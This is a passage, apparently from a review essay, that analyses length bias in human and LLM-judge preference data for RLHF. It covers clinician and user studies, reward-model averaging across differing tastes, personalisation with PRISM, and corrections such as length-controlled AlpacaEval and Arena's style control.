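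One of their examples shows how a longer answer can be more accurate. Asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the original model replied in one sentence that there were two. The trained model listed the ten letters one by one and correctly counted three. A single example proves little, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the larger tests, though the researchers warn it may be too weak to judge answers of this quality.

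For NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) went back to a simpler format, asking more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions for one overall preference and a reason of 10 to 50 words. The wider pool matters because *HelpSteer* had warned that its American raters might not share other cultures' ideas of helpfulness. But the new dataset has no verbosity rating, so researchers have to look for the influence of length in the written reasons.

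### What people prefer and what serves them

The main objection to this view is that people may sincerely prefer an answer when they rate it and still be worse off for relying on it. This can be tested in medicine, where experts can judge an answer's safety separately from its appeal. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. In each comparison, a clinician chose the better of two answers without knowing which of 13 language models had written each one. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The researchers focused on accuracy and harmlessness, and counted any score of −1 or below as a clinically meaningful failure.

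The winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones. The clinicians' most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the model in second place. Long answers also failed more often than short ones, at 50% against 24% on accuracy and 50% against 23% on harmlessness.

Elhassan and colleagues describe the association between preference and safety as negative, but their figures mostly suggest that there is hardly any. Across the 12 models in their main table, a model's preference score has a correlation of about −0.07 with its average harmlessness and about 0.12 with its accuracy. Among shorter answers, however, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62. Among longer answers, preference had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.01) and a weak negative one with harmlessness (−0.14).

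Longer answers may not be the cause of the mistakes. Difficult cases may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, and failures were also more common when the case description was long. The models also did not all face the same tasks. Some had to interpret images such as heart traces, which they usually got wrong.

The individual votes look less worrying than the rankings. In about 5,200 comparisons with full ratings, clinicians chose an answer they had scored lower for harmlessness only 4.0% of the time, and one they had scored lower for accuracy only 2.1%. More often the two answers tied on safety and clinicians chose on other grounds. When the researchers predicted the votes from different sets of ratings, those for length, clarity and completeness together did slightly better than those for accuracy and harmlessness.

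Elhassan and colleagues call the first of these sets "surface" features and conclude that presentation outweighs safety. It is hard to defend calling completeness a surface feature, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign or a drug interaction has a clinical fault. The two sets also overlap heavily in what they predict. The analysis can't show how much of the clinicians' preference was for length itself rather than fuller content, so it doesn't refute the view that people want detail for good reasons.

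### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), a study of ordinary users, isolates the effect of length better. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. In the main experiment on length, 179 of them saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

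People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. They did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical analysis favoured there being no real difference.

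The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check what they read. GPT-3.5 answered 52% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and people who had seen its answers got 51% right. A specialist might have used a longer explanation to spot a mistake. If so, long answers would be most misleading to the people who depend on them most, but Steyvers and colleagues did not compare experts with novices.

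If raters respond in the same way, they will reward explanations that make an answer more convincing without making it more reliable, and training will produce more such explanations. It is unclear how general the effect is. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied the style of explanations, not their length, and found no evidence that style substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

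Defenders of fuller answers can reply that these experiments show a limit of quick ratings and don't show that detail is unwanted. The clinicians judged text and did not follow what happened to patients. Steyvers and colleagues kept the answer fixed and varied only the explanation around it, so the extra words could not add a fact the reader needed. Their results also suggest a remedy other than brevity. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's actual confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer.

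Ratings also seem to reflect real differences in taste. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people who asked for shorter answers more often also gave length less weight when rating responses. That would be surprising if a preference for length were only a mistake raters make in a hurry.

Shortening answers can remove information that users need. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), telling Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that a user liked short answers cut its typical reply from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. For GPT-6 Luna, that share fell only from 97% to 94%, and every model tested was more likely to omit optional items than critical ones. But a user who sees only the short answer can't easily tell when something important is missing.

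## The view that one reward model cannot suit users who want different lengths

On the previous two views, a longer answer has about the same value for everyone who asks a given question. On the third view, the harm comes from averaging raters' different preferences. Even if every rater judged answers perfectly for their own purposes, a reward model fitted to all of them could still lengthen answers for people who prefer short ones.

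### How one score averages over different tastes

Take a prompt with one short answer and one long one. Let $u_g$ be how much more the long answer is worth to people in group $g$, in the same units as the reward model's scores. Each of them then picks it with probability $\sigma(u_g)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the raters, the long answer wins this share of all comparisons:

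$$p = \sum_g w_g\,\sigma(u_g)$$

The reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice, so training can only match the overall share. If the long answer scores $r$ points more than the short one, the average training loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(r) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)$$

The derivative of this loss is $\sigma(r) - p$, so the best fit has $\sigma(r) = p$, or $r = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

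Suppose 70% of raters gain 1 unit from the long answer and 30% lose 1. Then $p = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.269 = 0.592$, and the long answer gets a reward of 0.37. If instead 80% gain 0.5 and 20% lose 3, the long answer still wins slightly more than half the comparisons, although it leaves raters worse off on average. The last row of the table assumes a starting model that writes each answer half the time, and a $\beta$ of 0.05 as in the earlier example.

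| | 70% gain 1, 30% lose 1 | 80% gain 0.5, 20% lose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the long answer | 59.2% | 50.7% |
| Fitted reward for the long answer | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Average benefit of the long answer | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Share of long answers after training | over 99.9% | 64% |

With a 30% minority, the policy writes the long answer for almost everyone. This does more good than harm overall, but giving each group the answer it prefers would raise the average benefit from 0.4 to 0.7. With the 20% minority, training makes long answers more common even though they do more harm than good on average. A reward equal to the true average of −0.2 would have cut their share to about 2%.

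The error arises because the curve flattens at both ends. Someone who loses 3 units already rejects the long answer 95% of the time, so a larger loss can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. The average benefit turns negative once the minority loses more than 2 units, but the fitted reward stays positive until they lose about 4.6. However much they lose, the reward can't fall below −0.008.

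When answers come in many lengths, a single Bradley-Terry model may not even describe the raters' choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that a type of model can explain every individual and still fail to explain the population. Suppose every extra 100 tokens raises an answer's utility by 1 unit for the 70% of raters who prefer longer answers and lowers it by 1 unit for the 30% who prefer shorter ones. Raters will then choose the longer of two answers 59% of the time if it is 100 tokens longer, and 65% if it is 200 tokens longer. A Bradley-Terry model that rewards length at a constant rate and fits the first figure predicts 68% for the second.

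Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They measure the damage as the ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could provide to the average benefit the trained policy provides. In the case with the 20% minority, if each person's less preferred answer is worth nothing, the short answer is worth 3 units to 20% of people, an average of 0.6, and the long answer is worth 0.5 units to 80%, an average of 0.4. A policy that always wrote the long answer would then have a ratio of 1.5.

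Some loss is unavoidable if each person supplies only one comparison. When an answer can be worth at most $s$ units to anyone, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 1.7 when $s$ is 3. For large $s$, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice this minimum, and it can grow exponentially with $s$ when training must also keep the policy close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues find that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, stays near the minimum in both settings. It trains the policy to win comparisons against any rival policy instead of maximising a fitted score. These results describe the worst possible mix of tastes, and real mixes may do much less damage.

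### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's taste in length is one example. The paper's own example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the customers who rate it have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little reading, but the minority of poorer students, who want the fuller answer, lose information they need to pay for college.

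The researchers prove that, with unlimited data on every pair of answers, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. Suppose raters see short, medium and long answers:

- 45% prefer long, then medium, then short.
- 35% prefer short, then medium, then long.
- 20% prefer medium, then short, then long.

The medium answer wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while the short and long ones each win 45%. Training will favour the medium length, although only one person in five likes it best. Averaging therefore doesn't always make answers longer. The result depends on who rates the answers and which lengths they compare.

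The ranking can also match the average benefit, for example if people's departures from the average vary independently from one answer to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Tastes in length don't vary independently, because someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike another. The ranking may still be right in a particular case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings has risks, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

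As a remedy, researchers have proposed a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish them. For models trained on only one kind of comparison, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores in one case and 77% in the other. For a model trained on both, it explained only 53%, so the method had detected a conflict that the data did not label. A model like this could flag answers whose length readers disagree about, but it couldn't identify which length a particular reader wants.

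### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) change the aim of training. They first argue that a single reward model serves a group worse the more unusual its tastes are and the smaller its share of the raters. With two groups, the fitted choice rate differs from each group's actual rate by the gap between the two groups' rates, multiplied by the other group's share of the raters. In the case with a 30% minority, the groups choose the long answer 73% and 27% of the time, so the fitted rate is wrong by 14 percentage points for the majority and 32 for the minority.

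Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each reward model to its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Finally, it trains the policy to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

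The researchers tested this on film reviews with GPT-2, a small early language model. Of the simulated users, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. But this conflict was easy to resolve, because neither group cared about the feature that mattered to the other.

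In a later experiment, the raters' preferences on length did conflict. GPT-4 simulated one group that wanted concise answers and another that wanted very informative answers with all the background. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model, Tülu 2 7B.

| Training | Win rate, concise group | Win rate, informative group |
|---|---|---|
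| Single reward, equal groups | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Single reward, concise group 10 times larger | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Worst-off group protected | 54.5% | 56.0% |

When most of the simulated raters preferred concise answers, results were worse for the minority who wanted detail. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be chance, but the minority also did worse in two other pairs of simulated groups. The simulated raters followed explicit instructions, which made them much easier to sort into groups than real people would be.

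It is also hard to say which group is worst off, because comparisons fix each group's scores only up to an arbitrary constant. In the earlier case with a 30% minority, suppose there is no KL penalty and the policy writes the long answer with probability $q$. If the short answer counts as zero for everyone, the majority gets $q$ and the minority gets $-q$. The worst-off group then does best when $q$ is zero, so everyone gets the short answer. If each group's less preferred answer counts as zero instead, the majority gets $q$ and the minority gets $1-q$, and the worst-off group does best when the policy writes each answer half the time.

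The same comparisons fit both choices of zero. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows more generally that only a weighted sum of people's rewards always leads to the same best policy, whichever of the possible rewards one assumes. Protecting the worst-off group therefore requires a judgement about how well each group is doing, which preference data can't supply.

### How often raters disagree about length

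Whether this matters in practice depends on how much people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined individual raters' judgements in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The researchers included the HelpSteer2 pairs with the most disagreement, which the original release had left out.

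A pair of answers counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Verbosity was the most common reason, contributing to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format contributed to 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. In one example, the question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer used 356 words to set out factors to consider, and the other used 53 words to say that it depends on the person.

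These figures suggest that raters disagree about verbosity in roughly 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The estimates are rough because the researchers classified the reasons for disagreement by hand in small samples. The figures also suggest that raters' opposing tastes, and not only differences between questions, may have weakened the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

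A reward model that detected such disputes would give the two answers similar scores. To test this, the researchers estimated how often a disputed pair had a smaller gap in scores than a pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would give 50%. Two large public reward models got 49% and 40% on MultiPref, and the ordinary reward models that the researchers trained themselves got between 44% and 49%, so none of them tended to score disputed pairs more closely than agreed ones.

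This is worse than the averaging argument predicts, since a perfectly fitted model would score both answers equally when raters split evenly. One likely cause is that developers commonly keep only the majority's choice for each pair. In the case with a 30% minority, a majority of three raters would pick the long answer 64% of the time instead of 59%, which raises its fitted reward from 0.37 to 0.56. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training on every individual judgement did not help.

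A reward model that predicted both an average score and a spread did better, at about 60% on both datasets, and predicted raters' choices just as accurately. LLM judges had the same problem as ordinary reward models. On MultiPref, an LLM judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of pairs where they clearly agreed.

These disagreements don't prove that some people consistently want long answers and others short ones, because the same rater might want detail on one question and brevity on the next. Researchers need many ratings from each person to find out whether these preferences are stable.

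### Whether people differ consistently

In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants wrote their own prompts, up to four language models answered each opening prompt, and the participants rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reanalyses 29,347 answers from the dataset, written by 21 models and rated by 1,396 people. Before chatting, these people had also rated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety, but they were not asked about length.

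Length nevertheless had the strongest link with ratings among the 12 features the researchers measured. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the other features, the model and the order of display. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.7 points.

People also differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, though most seem to have favoured longer answers. The average weight was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's own ratings, and it varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would rate longer answers lower, other things being equal, and about as many would reward length at least twice as strongly as the average person.

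The evidence for stable differences between users comes mainly from one statistical model. In data simulated without such differences, the test statistic for length never rose above 8, compared with 103 in the real data. A second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result. The weight people gave to length also varied as much between one person's conversations as between people, and was higher for longer prompts and controversial topics, so a single personal setting would miss much of the variation.

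Participants could also comment on the answers in their own words. In these comments, 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked at least once for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers' search rules missed most indirect requests. These requests were linked to the weight people gave to length, even when the requests came from earlier conversations.

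The priorities people stated in the survey were much less informative. How they ranked the seven qualities did not predict the weight they gave to length. Their absolute ratings of importance had some connection with it, mainly because people who cared more about answers reflecting their values rewarded length less. The researchers had not expected this.

They did not report whether the weight on length varied with age, education, country or experience with AI. Adding demographic details and experience to their predictions lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. That suggests these traits are a poor guide to how someone will rate answers in general, but it doesn't rule out a link with length. In a separate test, people's experience with language models made no detectable difference to how well their stated priorities matched their ratings.

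These results are hard to apply to current chatbots, mainly because the median answer had only 57 words. Kirk, Liu and colleagues explain in *PRISM-X* (2026) that the models had instructions to stay under 50 words. Answers are now often many times longer. In one training run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, or roughly 350 words to 950. The candidate answers in *PIKA* (2025), a dataset for training language models, average about 5,000 characters. Someone who wants more than 57 words may not want 900, so the balance between requests for longer and shorter answers could easily reverse.

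### Whether knowing the person helps

The reanalysis also provides the best evidence against this view. If differences between people matter, information about a person should help predict which answers they prefer. A model fitted to everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by only 0.13 percentage points, while using a more flexible shared model, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. On these figures, developers would gain more from improving the shared reward model than from building a separate one for each user.

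An experiment with real conversations supports the same conclusion. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to compare several models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another had also learned an adjustment for each person. When participants chose the best of four opening answers, they picked the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, and the model without this extra training 22.0%. After full conversations, they rated the personalised model only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one.

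Personalisation did not stop the average answer from getting longer. Both trained models wrote longer opening answers than the model without the extra training, averaging 355 characters against 306. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57.

A shared model may do well partly because a user's prompt gives some evidence of what they prefer. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled ratings can learn to answer different kinds of prompt differently. This doesn't help when two people type the same question but want answers of different lengths.

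Defenders of the third view can reply that PRISM has too little data on each person, with a median of six conversations. The researchers estimated each person's weight on length twice, from different halves of their conversations, and the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.02. In simulated data with stable differences between people of the size they had found, the correlation was still only 0.04. Even real differences would therefore be almost impossible to measure for any one person from so few conversations. But accuracy did not clearly improve for people with more earlier conversations, so it is still unproven that longer histories would help.

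The measure of success may also understate the benefit of personal weights. If nearly everyone likes longer answers to some extent, knowing how strongly a person likes them will seldom change which of two answers ranks higher. Personal weights did make the predicted ratings slightly more accurate, though they left the order almost unchanged. An average over all participants could also hide a larger gain for the few who dislike length. But if the whole 0.13-point gain went to the estimated 9% who prefer shorter answers, their gain would be only about 1.4 points.

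Both studies used short answers, with opening replies of around 60 words. At that length, an unwanted extra sentence takes a few seconds to read, so neither study could measure what happens when someone who wants one sentence gets several hundred words.

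## How much of the preference for length is bias?

A longer answer can win a comparison because it contains more or because it merely looks more thorough. Only the second reason is bias, and many winning answers probably benefit from both. Researchers can count words exactly but can only estimate content, so any measure of length bias depends on how they adjust for content. The main measures make this adjustment differently, and for some reward models one measure shows a bias towards long answers while another shows a bias towards short ones.

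### How often the longer answer wins

The simplest measure of the preference for length is the share of comparisons that the longer answer wins. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, this share was between 56% and 63%. A share above 50% shows that raters lean towards longer answers, but it doesn't show why. It also counts a gap of five words the same as a gap of 500.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how users' preferences varied with the difference in length between two answers. Users of the company's chat application sometimes saw answers from two unnamed models side by side and chose between them. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Answers that differ this much in length almost certainly differ in content too, and the longer one may often have come from the better model.

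### Correlations across prompts and within them

Researchers often report the correlation between an answer's length and the score a reward model gives it. They can pool the answers to many prompts, or calculate the correlation for each prompt and take the average. In this invented example, the two methods give opposite results.

| Prompt | Words | Score | Score with 5 added for Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
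| What is the capital of Australia? | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| | 30 | 1 | 6 |
| How does a refrigerator work? | 110 | 6 | 6 |
| | 120 | 5 | 5 |
| | 130 | 4 | 4 |
| **Within-prompt correlation** | | −1 | −1 |
| **Pooled correlation** | | 0.79 | −0.87 |

For each prompt, the shortest answer scores highest, so the within-prompt correlation between length and score is −1. The pooled correlation is 0.79 because the answers about refrigerators are both longer and higher-scoring. Adding five points to every answer about Australia doesn't change how answers to the same prompt rank against each other, but it changes the pooled correlation to −0.87. Comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, so a pooled correlation can reflect differences between prompts that don't affect the policy.

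Real reward models show a similar discrepancy. *One Bias After Another* used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The average absolute correlation between length and score was 0.316 when answers to all prompts were pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The paper also tested an earlier correction by Huang and colleagues, which models the relation between length and score across all prompts. The correction cut the pooled figure to 0.037 but left the within-prompt figure at 0.116, partly because it turned a weak preference for length into a preference for brevity in three of the five models.

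The within-prompt correlation is the better guide to training and best-of-N, because both depend on differences between answers to the same prompt. But it still mixes the effect of length with that of content, and it measures only a straight-line trend, so it can miss a reward model that favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones.

### The same content at different lengths

A more direct test is to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik measured bias as the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

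| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, these scores have a standard error of up to 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o may have had no length bias.

In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer short, so the longer answer was more complete. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge that always chose the longer answer would also pass this test, so the result is informative mainly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which seem to reward completeness but not padding.

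Tests that compare an answer with an expanded version of it depend on the quality of the rewriting. Preferring the expanded version isn't bias if it adds a useful explanation, and a judge may mark it down for clumsy writing rather than for length.

### Holding length fixed with a regression

Researchers can also correct for length statistically, without changing the answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical answers graded by LLM judges. It compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher for one set of questions and 3.00 places higher for six-turn conversations. But the regression had no measure of content, and a medical answer twice as long may well cover more of what matters.

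The best-known correction of this type comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with an answer from a fixed baseline model and estimates the probability that it is better. The researchers fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

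Here $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, $m$ is the tested model and $b$ is the baseline. The first two terms are the models' general strengths. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so each further increase in the length gap matters less. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which can affect the two models differently.

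To calculate the length-controlled win rate, the researchers remove the length term and average over all $N$ instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose the tested model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a strength difference of −0.4, and the instruction term is 0.1. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, the length term is $\tanh(1)$, or 0.76. The formula then predicts that the judge will prefer the model's answer with probability $\sigma(0.46)$, or 61%. Without the length term, the probability is $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 43%.

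To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from unnamed models, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, favoured length more than the visitors did, because removing a preference they fully shared should not have brought the rankings closer. However, the improvement was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

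The method works best when a model writes both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the formula has to extrapolate to a length the model never uses.

Developers could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula attributed the many losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced this to 12.2%, and the published version includes that limit.

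### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses a similar correction for its own rankings, which it calculates from visitors' votes with a Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site at the time, describes how it added style to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

The $\beta$ terms are the strengths of the two models, $z$ lists the differences in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ gives the weight of each difference. For length, the difference is

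$$\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

which LMSYS then rescales so that it can compare the weights. Dividing by the total makes a gap of 20 tokens count for much more between short answers. Before rescaling, answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. The other three differences are in the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

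Length had a weight of 0.249, and no formatting feature had a weight above 0.031. If the differences between answers were rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win 56% of the time.

Even this modest weight changed the rankings. Controlling for length alone moved Grok 2 mini from 6th place to 15th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 8th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th. Controlling for both length and formatting put Grok 2 mini 18th, GPT-4o mini 11th and Claude 3 Opus 10th.

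The influence of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that style had different effects on answers based on web searches. It therefore stopped applying style control to its search rankings by default while it studied the difference.

### Why adjusting for length can remove thoroughness

Both corrections assume that length itself sways the judge or voter, and that a fair comparison should exclude this effect. Dubois and colleagues call length an unwanted mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects length, which then affects the verdict. LMSYS calls it a confounder, a feature that varies with a model's strength and distorts estimates of that strength. Neither formula has a term for how much an answer covers.

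Suppose, however, that thoroughness makes an answer both longer and better, and that the judge counts only facts. Each fact takes 50 tokens, and each extra one adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. A model that includes four more facts than its rival writes 200 extra tokens and wins 77% of the time. If the number of extra facts varies between prompts, a regression on the difference in tokens fits the verdicts perfectly with a weight of 0.006 per token and no difference in strength between the models. At equal length, it predicts a win rate of 50%. The correction has removed the model's whole advantage, even though the judge ignored length.

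In practice, length and coverage don't match exactly, so correcting for length removes only part of the value of thoroughness and can leave some padding unpenalised. The two 35-word answers about boiling an egg would get the same adjustment, although one contained four facts and the other contained one. The non-length reward gain has the same weakness.

Using a regression that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a delay with careful thought, but also that the regression may be missing some other cause. The weight on length could likewise reflect something the regression doesn't measure.

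LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. It says randomised trials would be needed to separate the two effects. Arena's *sentiment control*, which later extended the method to the emotional tone of answers, has the same limitation.

A length-controlled win rate is still useful for comparing models, particularly when developers might gain an advantage just by making answers longer. It estimates which model would win if both wrote the same amount. But the difference between the ordinary and length-controlled win rates includes both the appeal of length itself and the value of what the extra words contain, so it does not measure bias alone.

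### Do LLM judges favour length more than people do?

Researchers can measure an LLM judge's length bias relative to people without deciding how long an answer should be. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 70% of the time, the judge is biased towards longer answers relative to people, even if people are biased too.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of this type, which examined how GPT-4 judges ordinary answers. In an earlier, simpler test, other researchers had padded lists by repeating items. The repetition fooled GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10%.

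They first asked GPT-4 to compare answers to three creative writing prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did so when the gap was large. Since the longer answers might have been better, the researchers then turned to HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with chatbots that records which of two versions a person preferred. They defined verbosity bias as a difference between two error rates:

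$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Both models disagreed with people much more often when people had preferred the shorter answer.

This doesn't quite prove that GPT-4 favoured length more than people did. Suppose a person and a judge each choose the longer answer 60% of the time, independently of each other. The judge then disagrees with 60% of the person's choices of a shorter answer and 40% of the choices of a longer one. The metric, which is the difference between these rates, is 0.2, even though the person and the judge prefer longer answers equally. Saito and colleagues mention that the metric also ignores the size of the gap between the answers. They stress that a judge should sometimes take length into account, unlike attributes such as race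 or gender in other studies of bias.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the same metric, calculated from accuracy instead of errors, to test judges of answers about images. It mainly studies a related bias towards informative answers. The judges were more than 65% accurate on a test set where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised this share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. A biased judge can therefore be highly accurate on a test set where its bias usually favours the right answer.

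Newer comparisons also find that LLM judges favour length more than people do, but often not by much. For spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people. The most recent large comparison, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), collected human judgements on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time on average, and 12 LLM judges chose it 64.9% of the time. Relative to an even split, people therefore shared about two-thirds of the judges' preference for longer answers.

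The people in this study spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair of answers, checked facts when necessary and wrote a reason for each judgement. So their preference for longer answers is hard to explain as a hasty reaction to how an answer looks, although it could still include some bias.

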